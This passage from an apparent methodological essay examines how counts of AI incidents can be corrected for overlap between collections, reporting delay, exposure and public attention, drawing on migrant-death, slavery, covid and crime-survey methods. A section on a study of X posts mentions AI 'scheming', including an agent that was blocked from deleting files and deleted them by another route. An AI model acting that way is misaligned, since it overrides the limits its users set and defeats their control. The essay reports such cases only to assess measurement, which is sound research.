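| Contributors copy more from the other list | 200 | 150 | 90 | 333 |
| The first list adds foreign news that the second ignores | 300 | 150 | 60 | 750 |
| Researchers fail to match 12 of the shared incidents | 200 | 150 | 48 | 625 |
| Researchers remove 40 entries that describe no event | 160 | 150 | 60 | 400 |

In the second row, extra copying makes harm seem to fall by a third. An analyst who looked only at the two collections' totals, which stay at 200 and 150, would correctly conclude that harm had not changed. A correction that depends on the overlap can therefore be less accurate than no correction.

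The method is imprecise even when its assumptions hold. If the collections shared 60 incidents in each of two years, the estimated total would have to rise by about a quarter between those years for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

### How far the AI collections overlap

Some collections reuse another collection's records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes the MIT tracker as a re-annotation of AIID records. Treating the AIID and the tracker as two separate lists of 1,460 incidents would give an estimated total of 1,460 × 1,460 ÷ 1,460 = 1,460, which wrongly implies that no incidents went unrecorded.

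Some aviation accident collections have long copied from others. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combined 128 sources of accident data and found that most pairs of sources shared few occurrences. The heavy overlaps were between global compilations, and between an investigating authority and a compilation that rewrites its reports. The largest overlap, 3,354 occurrences, was between the Aviation Safety Network and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

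The AIID, AIM and AIAAIC are less closely tied, but they aren't independent. AIAAIC has submitted incidents to the AIID. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) addresses people who are building on the AIID, and any new collection that starts from its records will overlap with it. Shared news coverage probably causes more of the overlap than copying does, because heavily covered events tend to reach all three collections. The overlap therefore consists largely of famous cases, and an estimate of unrecorded incidents based on it will probably be too low.

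Researchers have merged these collections, but usually to get rid of duplicates, and the published totals then no longer show the overlap. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, for instance, excluded duplicates and credited each of its 1,331 incidents involving children to a single source. The largest merger is the one by Allmendinger and colleagues. Of their 9,001 incidents, 2,872 come from the AIID and AIAAIC combined, and 6,129 appear only in AIM. These totals don't reveal how many of the 2,872 are also in AIM, and the estimate depends entirely on that number:

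| Incidents shared with AIM (assumed) | AIM's total | Estimated total | On none of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6,629 | about 38,100 | about 29,100 |
| 1,000 | 7,129 | about 20,500 | about 11,500 |
| 2,000 | 8,129 | about 11,700 | about 2,700 |

It should be possible to count the true overlap from the records, but the count would partly depend on the rules for matching them. Allmendinger and colleagues instructed their language model to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because a missed match only leaves a duplicate, while a wrong match erases an incident. This is sensible for a list of incidents, but in capture-recapture it lowers the overlap and raises the estimate. Another of their rules has the opposite effect. The model checked for actual harm only in AIM entries that had no counterpart in the AIID or AIAAIC, so a doubtful entry was more likely to be kept if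 it was on two lists.

Dates cause further mismatches. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date a collection listed it under, the listed date was a median of 117 days after the harm began. For a quarter of these incidents, the gap was at least 485 days. If one collection lists a fraud under 2024 and another under 2025, a researcher who compares the lists year by year will count it as two unmatched incidents. It is safer to match incidents across all years first and then give each one a single date.

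Sometimes there is no correct way to match records between collections. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some patterns of incidents are structurally ambiguous. If one collection has a single record for a fraud campaign and another has five records for its victims, the number of shared incidents could be zero, one or five.

Matching news reports instead of finished entries is one way to avoid the problem of differing definitions. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) pooled about 5,000 reports from the AIID and over 4,500 from AIAAIC with several news archives, the largest of which has 674 million articles. They screened everything the same way, keeping only reports that identify the main actor, the type of incident, the AI system, and a time or place. For each report, their software finds the 150 most similar by full text and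 the 150 most similar by these details, and a classifier then judges whether each pair describes the same incident. A researcher could use such a dataset to count how many incidents in the archives are missing from the AIID. However, the screening favours well-described events, which collections probably already include.

Researchers have measured overlap for lists of AI systems, which are easier to match than incidents. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) found 48 Norwegian systems in both the country's own inventory and PSTW, a transnational one. Its percentages imply that the two lists contain about 179 and 65 systems, so the formula gives an estimate of roughly 242, with 81% on at least one list. For France, 17 matches between lists of about 120 and 80 give an estimate of 565, with only 32% on at least one list. Norway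 may have more complete registers, but the same result would appear if PSTW had imported more records from Norway than from France.

### Harms that no outlet covers

Capture-recapture can only estimate the number of events that had some chance of getting onto a list. Suppose that, besides the 100 dramatic and 900 quiet events in the earlier example, a faulty model refuses loans to 5,000 people who never learn why. No newspaper reports these cases, so the lists and their overlap don't change, and the estimate is still 360. Even a perfect correction for copying and unequal chances of being listed would raise it only to 1,000.

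All three AI collections rely mainly on published reports, so the overlap between them could at best show how many *published* incidents all three missed, such as those that only a small Albanian newspaper covered.

Among the chatbot cases that Mengesha and colleagues studied, the AIID had six cases of individual people for 2025 and AIM had three. If the collections share all three of AIM's cases, the formula gives a total of six. If they share one, it gives 18, and if they share none, it gives no answer. With so few newsworthy cases, the formula can't give a total above 18, far below the 4 million harmful replies that Mengesha and colleagues estimated from usage data.

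### Extra lists, separate groups and random samples

A third list can reveal copying between the first two. In the version of the first example where the true total is 920, a list of 184 incidents from court files, independent of both collections, would contain 58 of the 290 incidents that the collections hold between them. Treating the two collections as one list then gives an estimate of 290 × 184 ÷ 58 = 920, which is correct however much the collections copy from each other.

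If the third list may also depend on the others, researchers can fit a model that allows for a link between each pair of lists. Three lists give seven observable groups: one for incidents on all three lists, three for incidents on exactly two, and three for incidents on only one. The model estimates the number of incidents on no list from the counts in these groups. Researchers have to assume that the link between any two lists is the same for incidents on the third list as for those not on it. They can't check this assumption without knowing how many incidents are on no list.

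Stratification deals with unequal chances of being recorded by dividing incidents into groups that are alike and estimating each group separately. In the earlier example, this gives the correct totals of 90 × 90 ÷ 81 = 100 dramatic events and 90 × 90 ÷ 9 = 900 quiet ones. Real incidents don't divide so neatly, and small groups have few overlaps, which makes their estimates unstable. If the collections had shared seven quiet events instead of nine, the estimate of 900 would have risen to almost 1,160.

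The most reliable remedy is to build one of the lists from a random sample, which Doerfler and colleagues call an "anchor stream". A random sample is independent of the other list by design, however unrepresentative that other list is. In their example, the first list consisted of hospitals' reports of breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta. For the second, staff reviewed the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients, whether or not anyone had reported a recurrence.

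The same method could work for a set of files that contains AI incidents. Suppose a court has 10,000 case files, and the AIID holds 40 incidents from them. Researchers read a random 5% of the files and find 12 incidents, ten of them missing from the AIID. Each of those ten represents 20 missing incidents in the full set, so the estimated total is 40 + 10 ÷ 0.05 = 240. The estimate applies only to that court and has a wide margin of error, from about 120 to 360, but it requires no assumption about how the AIID found its cases.

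### Migrant deaths in the Mediterranean

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) addresses a problem much like that of AI incidents: scattered events, incomplete reports, and media that may repeat what officials say. It uses a database run by the International Organization for Migration, a UN agency. For February 2014 to December 2025, the database records 1,562 deadly incidents on the route, in which 25,712 people died or went missing.

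The researchers had a single database, so they made four overlapping lists from it by grouping its incidents by the types of source recorded for them. International organisations had reported 72% of the incidents, the media 30%, charities and other non-governmental groups 17%, and government bodies 11%.

Their model sorts incidents into hidden classes, each with its own chance of appearing on each list and its own typical number of deaths. One class might consist of small dinghies that sink far from Europe, and another of large boats whose sinkings several coastguards respond to. In the model, the lists are independent within a class, but not overall, because some classes are more visible than others. The mix of classes can differ between summer and winter each year.

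Zens and Sigman estimate that there were 2,170 to 2,952 deadly incidents and 31,922 to 41,413 deaths. The database would then hold 53–72% of the incidents and 62–81% of the deaths. Its share of deaths is larger because small incidents are harder to notice. The chance of being recorded was slightly over 60% for an incident with few deaths and roughly 75% for a larger one.

They repeated the analysis with three and five lists, with other ways of dividing up the years, and with 243 different sets of starting assumptions. Most results fell within or close to the main range. These checks show that the estimate doesn't depend on one modelling choice, but all the versions use the same noted sources. If a newspaper's report echoes a coastguard's statement in ways the classes don't capture, every estimate will be too low.

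The database's staff may also have recorded only the first source or two for an incident. In the two-list formula, these omissions make the estimate of hidden incidents too high, although Zens and Sigman expect them to make their own estimate too low. If staff note only one source for 30 of the 60 shared incidents in the first example, the lists shrink to about 185 and 135 and the estimated total rises from 500 to about 830.

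The study gives some reason to trust the recorded trend. Recorded deaths fell from 4,572 in 2016 to 1,286 in 2025, while the estimated chance that an incident was recorded stayed fairly steady, even though the agency changed its sources and gained staff after 2017. The estimate is steady partly because the model assumes that each class of incident has the same chance of being recorded every year, so the overall chance can change only when the mix of classes does. The estimates are least certain for the early years, when most of the unrecorded deaths seem to have occurred.

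Someone could try this with the AIID, where many incidents have several reports attached, by sorting the reports into news, court documents, company statements and official records. Incomplete notes would be a bigger problem there because contributors mostly submit news articles, and an editor who has a good article has little need to look for a court file on the same incident.

### The dispute over modern slavery

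Estimates of modern slavery have been more controversial. In 2014 the British government estimated that there were between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims in the UK in 2013. Bernard Silverman, then the Home Office's chief scientific adviser, calculated the figure from lists kept by police forces, local authorities, charities and others. The lists included 2,744 people in total, most of whom appeared on only one, so the estimate depended on the small number who appeared on more than one.

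Whitehead and colleagues later argued that the method was unreliable for this purpose. Organisations that help victims often refer them to one another, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. But a victim already in one organisation's care may never come to another's notice, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. It is hard to know which effect is stronger.

Statisticians have since improved the methods. *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* (Silverman, 2020) compares classical and Bayesian approaches, and *Multiple systems estimation for sparse capture data* (Chan, Silverman and Vincent, 2021) deals with pairs of lists that have nobody in common. This work makes better use of scarce overlaps, but it can't settle the main objection, because two models can fit the recorded cases equally well and still imply very different numbers of hidden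 ones. Zens and Sigman likewise acknowledge that every method of this type relies on untestable assumptions.

### What a credible estimate for AI would need

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of AI incidents. One based only on the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC would have most of the weaknesses of the slavery estimate, and all three lists draw mainly on the news. It would be more useful to merge them into one list and compare it with records that don't depend on news coverage.

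Court files are the most accessible of these. When a judge fines a lawyer for citing invented cases, the order goes on file even if no newspaper mentions it. Lawsuits against chatbot companies are less suitable because the complaint often prompts the news story, so they would overlap too much with the collections.

An insurer's records of fraud losses or damaged cars could be a good second list, because people make claims to get money rather than publicity, and a claim usually has a date and a sum attached. But the insurer would have to agree to share the records, and its staff would have to note whether AI was involved. Many insurers probably don't record this, and an unlabelled AI incident can't be matched with one on the other list.

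Regulators' files are useful where a law requires reports, as with self-driving cars in California. But the regulator's list and the incident collection must cover the same kinds of events. The state's collision list, which Abraham and colleagues used, seems to lack the Cruise dragging accident, possibly because the reporting rule covers only cars on testing permits. An overlap formula would count that gap as a chance omission, which would raise the estimate of unrecorded collisions. Researchers would first have to limit both lists to the same category, such as injuries involving cars on testing permits in California.

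The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities to AIM. This should bring in incidents that the press missed, but the best lists for comparison could then stop being independent of AIM. If AIM's entries record which source first supplied each incident, researchers can still separate the court cases from the news and measure the overlap. Otherwise the additions will look like a rise in AI harm, and researchers will have one fewer independent list for checking whether the rise is real.

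## Adjusting counts for delay, exposure and attention

Capture-recapture needs a second list of incidents, and for most AI harms nobody has a suitable one. Analysts can instead take the count from a single collection and adjust it for late records, growth in AI use, and changes in public attention. Abraham and colleagues make all three adjustments to the deepfake incidents in the AIID, so their analysis gives a good idea of what the approach can achieve.

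### Late records

Nowcasting estimates the final count for a recent period from the count so far:

**estimated final count = count so far ÷ share expected to have arrived**

A recent count can be corrected for reporting delay by dividing it by the share of incidents that had usually been recorded at the same point in earlier periods. If the database typically held 60% of a quarter's eventual incidents three months after the quarter ended, and it holds 60 incidents for the latest quarter at the same age, the estimate is 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100, with a margin of error of about 16 either way. Estimates for very recent periods are less reliable. If only 20% of the records have usually arrived, one extra incident recorded because of a news story raises the estimate by five.

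Nowcasting estimates how many incidents the collection will eventually hold. It doesn't estimate how many happened, because harms that no newspaper covers never enter the collection.

The method also assumes that records keep arriving at the old pace. Suppose a quarter will again end up with 100 incidents, but editors with more help have already entered 80 after three months. Dividing by the old 60% gives an estimate of 133, a false rise of a third. If the main editor was away and the database holds only 45, the estimate is 75. The AIID's pace does change, as its recent searches for old cases show. Abraham and colleagues leave such editorial changes to future delay models.

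Their own correction seems to measure the wrong delay. They count the days from the incident to the "report date". For deepfake incidents after 2021, the median delay is one day, and 97.7% were reported within four months. Delays that short suggest that the report date is when a news article was published, not when the database record was created. By May 2026, a correction using press delays would have treated 2025 as complete, but the AIID's editors later added dozens of incidents from that year (of all kinds, not just deepfakes).

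Reporting delays also look shorter than they are because analysts can measure them only for incidents already in the database. A deepfake from August 2025 that is first reported in 2027 isn't in a copy of the database from October 2025, so the recent incidents in that copy all have short delays.

Old copies of the database make it fairly easy to test an adjustment for reporting delay. An analyst can take a copy from a year ago, estimate the final count for what was then the latest quarter, and compare that estimate with today's count. If the estimates for several past quarters were wrong by 30%, the newest one may be too.

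### Growth in use

The simplest way to adjust for exposure is to divide each month's count by that month's exposure. When the counts are small and erratic, statisticians usually put both into a regression:

**log(expected count) = a + b × time + log(exposure)**

Here a sets the overall level, and b is how fast recorded incidents per unit of exposure grow over time. If time is in months and b is 0.02, they grow by about 2% a month. The term log(exposure), called an offset, has no coefficient to estimate because the analyst assumes that twice as much exposure means twice as many incidents.

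The analyst also has to choose a model of how much the counts vary by chance. The usual Poisson model assumes that incidents occur independently. Deepfake incidents often come in bursts, as they did after the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024, so Abraham and colleagues use a negative binomial model, which allows for more variation.

### Public attention

To adjust for attention, they add a measure of it to the regression, and they let the trend over time curve:

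**log(expected count) = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + b₃ × attention + log(exposure)**

A positive b₂ means growth is speeding up. The coefficient b₃ shows how the count changes with attention when time and exposure stay the same. The offset represents exposure, the attention term represents the recording probability, and the time terms should capture whatever else affects the count, including the harm rate.

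Their measure of attention is worldwide Google searches for "deepfake", which Google says it reports as a share of all searches, on a scale from 0 to 100. A rise of about 24 points (one standard deviation) is associated with 1.88 times as many incidents. But the margin of error runs from about 0.85 to 4.2 times, so the data are compatible with attention having no effect and with it quadrupling the count.

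Google Trends calculates its index from a sample of searches, and *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021) found that two samples for the same topic can have a correlation as low as 0.496. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) notes that a change in Google's sampling in January 2022 raised the figures, so later values aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

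### The deepfake analysis

Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from the total number of stars (bookmarks) given to eight face-swapping or voice-cloning programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months because old tools fall out of use.

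Abraham and colleagues then calculated each month's "excess risk", the log of the actual count minus the log of the regression's predicted count. A break-detection algorithm found that excess risk rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months. The raw count rose sharply only in 2023, so they conclude that the underlying risk shifted a year before the raw count did. They link the break to the release of Roop and FaceFusion, two free face-swapping programs.

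Roop and FaceFusion were released too late to explain a break in March 2022. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Roop's GitHub page to 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's to 17 August 2023, 14 and 17 months after the break. In their own list of programs, Abraham and colleagues describe Roop as the tool that triggered "the 2023 viral explosion". The two programs may still help to explain the surge in the raw count.

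The early data are also sparse. The database averaged 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month before the break, or about 14 in five years, so most months had none. Zero has no logarithm, so excess risk in those months depends on the small number used in its place. This affects the paper's policy claims. It reports a large, statistically significant fall in risk from the three months before TikTok changed its rules in August 2020 to the three months after. At the average rates for that period, each three-month window would contain about one incident or none.

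A more basic problem is that the predicted count already includes the trend over time, so subtracting it removes any growth in harm that follows a smooth curve. If the harm rate had doubled every year while exposure and attention stayed constant, the curve would fit perfectly and excess risk would be zero throughout. A break in excess risk therefore shows where the curve fits badly, which could easily happen with a count that stayed near zero for five years and then jumped.

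### What the sensitivity checks test

Abraham and colleagues repeated the analysis with half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months for the stars, different assumptions about how much the counts vary, and different penalties, which control how readily the algorithm adds a break. Every version they report has a quiet early period and a busier later one. About 280 of the 296 incidents fall after March 2022, so almost any method would produce this pattern.

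The date of the break is less stable. When the algorithm divides the series into five periods instead of three, the main rise comes in January 2023. In the half-life checks, it comes in February 2022 or September 2021. The September result used the same half-life and penalty as the main analysis, which gave March 2022, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The five-period version also undermines the claim that risk never came back down. From February to September 2025, excess risk was close to its average for the whole series, even though the database recorded 13.2 incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. Abraham and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether risk had returned to normal or stars had grown faster than incidents.

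None of these checks tests whether stars measure exposure. A star shows that a programmer was interested in a tool, not that anybody used it to make a deepfake. According to Roop's instructions, installing it requires technical skills. A fraudster who pays for a face-swapping website needs neither Roop nor a GitHub account, and one person with a downloaded copy can make thousands of videos without adding a star. Programs also gain stars when they are in the news, so star counts partly measure attention. The eight programs were the most popular ones in December 2025, so tools that were popular in 2018 and then disappeared are left out, which makes early exposure look too low.

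Rescaling the star index to run from 10 to 100 caused a further distortion. Fixing both ends of the scale limits growth in exposure to tenfold, however much the stars increased. Multiplying every value by the same number would do no harm, because it preserves the ratios between months, and only those matter. Recorded incidents grew 66-fold, from 0.2 to 13.2 a month. If the number of deepfakes made had also grown 66-fold, incidents per deepfake would not have changed, but the index could account for only a tenfold increase. The remaining factor of 6.6 would appear in the regression as an effect of time or attention.

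Abraham and colleagues say their results describe reporting in relation to the availability of tools, not risk per unit of exposure. That is fair, but it means the analysis can't show whether deepfakes became more harmful.

### When harm draws the attention

Adjusting for attention could give the wrong trend even if attention were measured perfectly. Attention makes an incident more likely to be recorded, but incidents also cause attention, since people pay attention to deepfakes partly because deepfakes hurt people. A regression that removes everything associated with attention therefore also removes some of the real change in harm.

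Suppose the number of people harmed by deepfakes quadruples, exposure stays the same, and the database keeps recording 1% of cases, so its count also quadruples. Victims, their relatives and newspaper readers search for "deepfake", and searches rise by two standard deviations. Under the coefficient above, that rise predicts 1.88 × 1.88 ≈ 3.53 times as many incidents. The adjusted count therefore grows by only 13% (4 ÷ 3.53), even though the number of people harmed has quadrupled.

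Google Flu Trends used searches about influenza to estimate influenza itself rather than public attention to it, on the reasonable assumption that sick people look up their symptoms. According to *GoogleTrendArchive* (2026), the estimates became increasingly inaccurate. Searches reflect both illness and publicity, in proportions that change, so an analyst can't safely treat them as a measure of either one alone.

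A better variable would affect press coverage without being affected by AI harm. When an earthquake or the Olympics fills the newspapers, reporters have less space for AI, but AI-enabled fraud presumably continues as before. If fewer of the incidents from those weeks ever reach the AIID, the difference would show how much coverage affects recording. But an estimate from a few busy weeks might not apply to changes in newsrooms over several years.

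### Comparing incidents with general discussion

Another way to allow for attention is to check whether reports of one problem are growing faster than discussion of AI in general. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) used posts on X instead of news reports to do this for "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its user or developer didn't intend. The paper's count also includes behaviour that is only disobedient or only deceptive, such as an agent that was blocked from deleting files and found another way to delete them.

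The study collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI together with words for scheming or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a chat. A language model picked out 183,420 that might describe scheming. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents with a score of at least 5.

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
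|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that might describe scheming | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

All three rows come from the same site over the same months, so if people on X had begun to complain more about AI in general, the rows should have grown at similar rates. They did not, so a general increase in complaints is a poor explanation for the fivefold rise.

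Several other explanations remain. Neither comparison adjusts for how much people used AI agents, and several popular agent products came out during those months. If use of agents tripled and users became 1.7 times as likely to post about a given incident, incidents per use would have hardly changed, since 4.9 ÷ (3 × 1.7) ≈ 0.96. The tripling is illustrative, but growth on that scale is plausible for a new kind of product.

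Publicity can also affect one kind of post without affecting the rest. After a widely shared story about an agent that wiped somebody's files, users may start posting screenshots of similar accidents, as patients report a side effect they have just read about, while the total number of complaints about AI would barely change. The count would also rise if users learned to include clearer screenshots. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest score that qualifies, so many posts that would once have scored 4 would then count.

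The comparison can also understate a real rise in scheming. The posts in the second row include the incidents themselves and people's reactions to them, so a real rise would increase general discussion too. Dividing by that discussion would remove part of the rise, just as controlling for searches does.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use of agents or changes in reporting could explain the increase, and that their method can't reliably track how prone AI models are to scheme. Later figures suggest the growth wasn't steady, though they come from a second-hand summary. 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* puts the same research centre's count at 306 for July 2026, up 94% from June. That implies about 158 in June, half as many as in the last month of the original study.

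AIM, the OECD's news-based collection, also recorded the study's publication, in the entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). A study that counted nearly 700 incidents thus added one item to AIM's total.

### Why counts can't separate harm from recording

A count reflects only the product of how much harm occurs and what share of it is recorded, so a more sophisticated regression wouldn't solve the problem. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) shows this for tuberculosis in Brazil, where doctors must report every case but the authorities still miss some.

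Their model has two parts. The true number of cases in a region varies around an expected value, λ (lambda), and each case has a probability π (pi) of being reported. Together these give:

**expected number of recorded cases = λ × π**

If a region records about 80 cases a year, the true yearly rate λ could be 100 with a recording probability π of 80%, or λ could be 800 with π at 10%. Both pairs of values give the same average recorded count and the same variation from year to year, so more years of data can't show which is right. Likewise, a rise in recorded cases could come from a rise in λ, in π or in both, and the counts alone can't separate these explanations.

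Extra variables help only if the analyst knows which part of the model they belong to. Stoner and colleagues used unemployment, crowded housing and similar conditions to predict the true number of cases, and the share of patients who started treatment within a day to predict reporting. When they swapped the two kinds of variable in a simulation, the estimates were worse than those from a model with neither. They advise leaving out a variable when there is substantial doubt about where it belongs. That doubt clearly applies to search interest in deepfakes.

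Stoner and colleagues needed information from outside the counts to estimate how many tuberculosis cases went unreported. The World Health Organization had estimated that Brazil detected 91%, 84% and 87% of its cases in 2012, 2013 and 2014. From these figures, they assumed that a typical region reported about 88% of its cases, and probably between 70% and 96%. Their model then estimated the missing cases in each of 557 regions. By its estimates, tens of thousands of cases may have gone unreported each year, and the regions slowest to start treatment were about two-thirds as likely to report a case as the fastest.

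The outside information has to be fairly accurate, because in simulations the model's margins of error became unreliable when the assumed reporting rate was too far from the truth. Even the Brazilian estimates, with ranges of 78–100% for 2012 and 75–100% for 2014, are too rough to show whether reporting got better or worse. No comparable estimate exists for AI incidents. The probability that a given harm is recorded could be 10% or 0.01%, and if an analyst assumes a figure, the result will mostly reflect that assumption.

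### Giving a range

An alternative is to estimate how much exposure and the recording probability could plausibly have changed, divide the growth in the count by both, and report the resulting range of changes in the harm rate. From 2024 to 2025, the AIID's count grew by a factor of 1.55. Suppose exposure grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.0, and the recording probability changed by a factor of between 0.9 and 1.5. These ranges are judgements. Dividing by the two high figures gives the lowest estimate, 1.55 ÷ (2.0 × 1.5) ≈ 0.52, and dividing by the two low ones gives the highest, about 1.33. The harm rate may therefore have fallen by almost half or risen by a third, so the direction of the change is unknown.

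The next table shows what better information would achieve.

| Growth in exposure | Growth in recording probability | Change in harm rate | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 to 2.0 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.52 to 1.33 | 1.04 to 1.73 |
| exactly 1.4 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.74 to 1.23 | 1.04 to 1.73 |
| 1.3 to 2.0 | exactly 1.0 | 0.78 to 1.20 | 1.55 |
| 1.3 to 1.4 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.01 to 1.33 | 1.41 to 1.73 |

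To tell whether the harm rate rose or fell, the analyst needs fairly good figures for both exposure and recording, as in the last row. Perfect knowledge of only one wouldn't be enough. Total harm rose in every row, though only barely at the low end of the first two. If the count's margin of error is included, with a true ratio anywhere from 1.3 to 1.8, the first row's range for total harm widens to between 0.87 and 2.0, so a small fall is possible.

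The extremes are less likely than the middle because they require every factor to be at its limit at once. An analyst could run a simulation that gives each combination a probability, as Mengesha and colleagues did for chatbots and self-harm. But those probabilities would also be judgements, and reporting a single final percentage can hide them.

Ranges are more informative when a count has grown a lot. In Abraham and colleagues' five-period version, the AIID averaged 0.7 deepfake incidents a month from October 2021 to December 2022 and 6.7 a month from January 2023 to January 2025. The average rose nearly tenfold, or at least about fivefold after allowing for chance. The algorithm chose the dividing line to make the periods differ, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat. But even if a deepfake incident became three times as likely to be recorded, the number of such incidents rose by about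 two-thirds or more. Publicity could explain the whole increase only if recording became at least five times as likely.

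## Estimating harm from surveys, company data and complete samples

Estimates of the change in AI harm have wide ranges because nobody knows how much the recording probability has changed. Epidemiologists face the same problem with infectious diseases. They often pick a sample of people in which they can find nearly every case, then check how many of those cases the health authority already had on file. Suppose they test 1,000 people and find 60 infections, 20 of them on file. Each recorded case then stands for three real ones. Epidemiologists call this factor a multiplier:

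**estimated total = recorded count × multiplier**

If the authority has 5,000 cases on file for the whole city, the estimate is 15,000. The multiplier, here 3, is 1 divided by the probability that a case is on file, so it changes whenever that probability does.

### Covid infections per reported case

American researchers measured the multiplier for covid repeatedly and found that it changed a lot. In *Estimated SARS-CoV-2 antibody seroprevalence trends and relationship to reported case prevalence*, Wiegand, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested about 1.47 million blood samples left over from routine medical tests. They looked for an antibody that people develop after an infection but not after a vaccine used in the United States. To get the multiplier for each period, they divided the increase in the share of people with the antibody by the increase in the share officially recorded as cases.

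| Period | Infections per reported case | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 (earlier studies of metropolitan areas) | 6 to 24 | |
| November 2020–January 2021 | 2.8 | 2.8–2.9 |
| April–July 2021 | 1.1 | 0.6–1.7 |
| July–September 2021 | 2.3 | 2.0–2.5 |
| September–December 2021 | 2.2 | 2.0–2.5 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | 3.1 | 3.0–3.3 |

Suppose a state reported 100,000 cases in spring 2021 and another 100,000 the following winter. Reported cases would be flat, but infections would have risen from about 110,000 to 310,000. An official who applied the previous winter's multiplier of 2.8 to the spring cases would have estimated 280,000 infections, about two and a half times the actual number.

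Changes in testing probably explain much of the movement in the multiplier. Tests were scarce in spring 2020, and by the winter of 2021–22 many people were testing themselves at home, where authorities would not count the results. The multiplier also varied by place. *Accounting for assay performance when estimating the temporal dynamics in SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence* found that states ranked quite differently by antibodies than by reported cases.

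The reference sample can also be wrong. The blood came from people who were already seeing a doctor, and they may differ from everyone else. Antibodies also fade, and some tests stop detecting them sooner than others. The measured share of people who have ever had covid can therefore fall, even though fading antibodies don't change the true share. Wiegand and colleagues adjusted all their results to a single test to limit this problem.

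### Crime surveys and police records

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) normally interviews about 240,000 people a year about crimes they suffered in the previous six months, and asks whether the police found out. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives the share of crimes that the police found out about. Dividing one by that share gives the multiplier for estimating total crimes from the number known to the police.

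| Crime | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 | Multiplier, 2023 | Multiplier, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 44.7% | 47.9% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Robbery | 42.4% | 73.4% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Rape and sexual assault | 46.0% | 23.6% | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72.4% | 75.0% | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The multiplier for all violent crime hardly changed, but those for robbery and sexual assault changed a lot, in opposite directions. In the survey, robberies fell from about 732,000 to 642,000, a difference that could be due to chance. But robberies known to the police rose from about 310,000 to 471,000. Anyone who saw only the police figures would think robbery had grown by about half.

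Some of these swings are probably noise, because only half the usual sample answered the standard questionnaire in 2024. The other half answered a redesigned one. BJS accepted less precise estimates for that year so that it could compare the two versions and avoid mistaking the effect of new questions for a change in crime.

Two sources that have matched for years can stop matching. According to *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025), the FBI's rate of serious violence was close to the rate that survey respondents said they had reported to the police for most years from 2000 to 2019. The two have diverged somewhat since 2020. The survey's rate for all violent crime, reported or not, rose from 16.5 to 23.5 per 1,000 people between 2021 and 2022, while News From The States describes police-recorded violence as relatively stable from 2015 to 2024. Either source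 could have changed, and a multiplier from 2019 would have given a poor estimate for 2022.

The survey also leaves out murder, because BJS can't interview the victims. For the same reason, a survey about chatbots would miss people who killed themselves.

### Why one multiplier can't correct a trend

Multiplying two years' totals by the same number doesn't change the percentage growth between them. This limitation applies to Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of the number of victims of deepfake investment scams. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Multiplying the complaints by roughly 20 gives about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million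 in 2025.

The estimate grows by almost half, the same proportion as the complaints. But if the share of victims who complained rose from 4.8% to 7.1%, the number of victims didn't grow. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as low and don't use the multiplier to claim a trend in harm per attempted scam.

For most AI harms, a multiplier for an incident collection would be hard to measure even once. Suppose a collection records one in every 1,000 cloned-voice frauds, and researchers find 1,000 victims by checking randomly chosen bank files. They should expect one of those cases to be in the collection, and there is a 37% chance that none will be. The estimated multiplier could easily be 1,000 (one match), 500 (two matches) or undefined (no matches).

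The researchers wouldn't need the collection, though. They could scale up directly from the share of files they had read, and do the same a year later to get a trend. Multipliers are most useful when the recorded count is large and the complete sample is small, as with covid.

### Asking people about harm from AI

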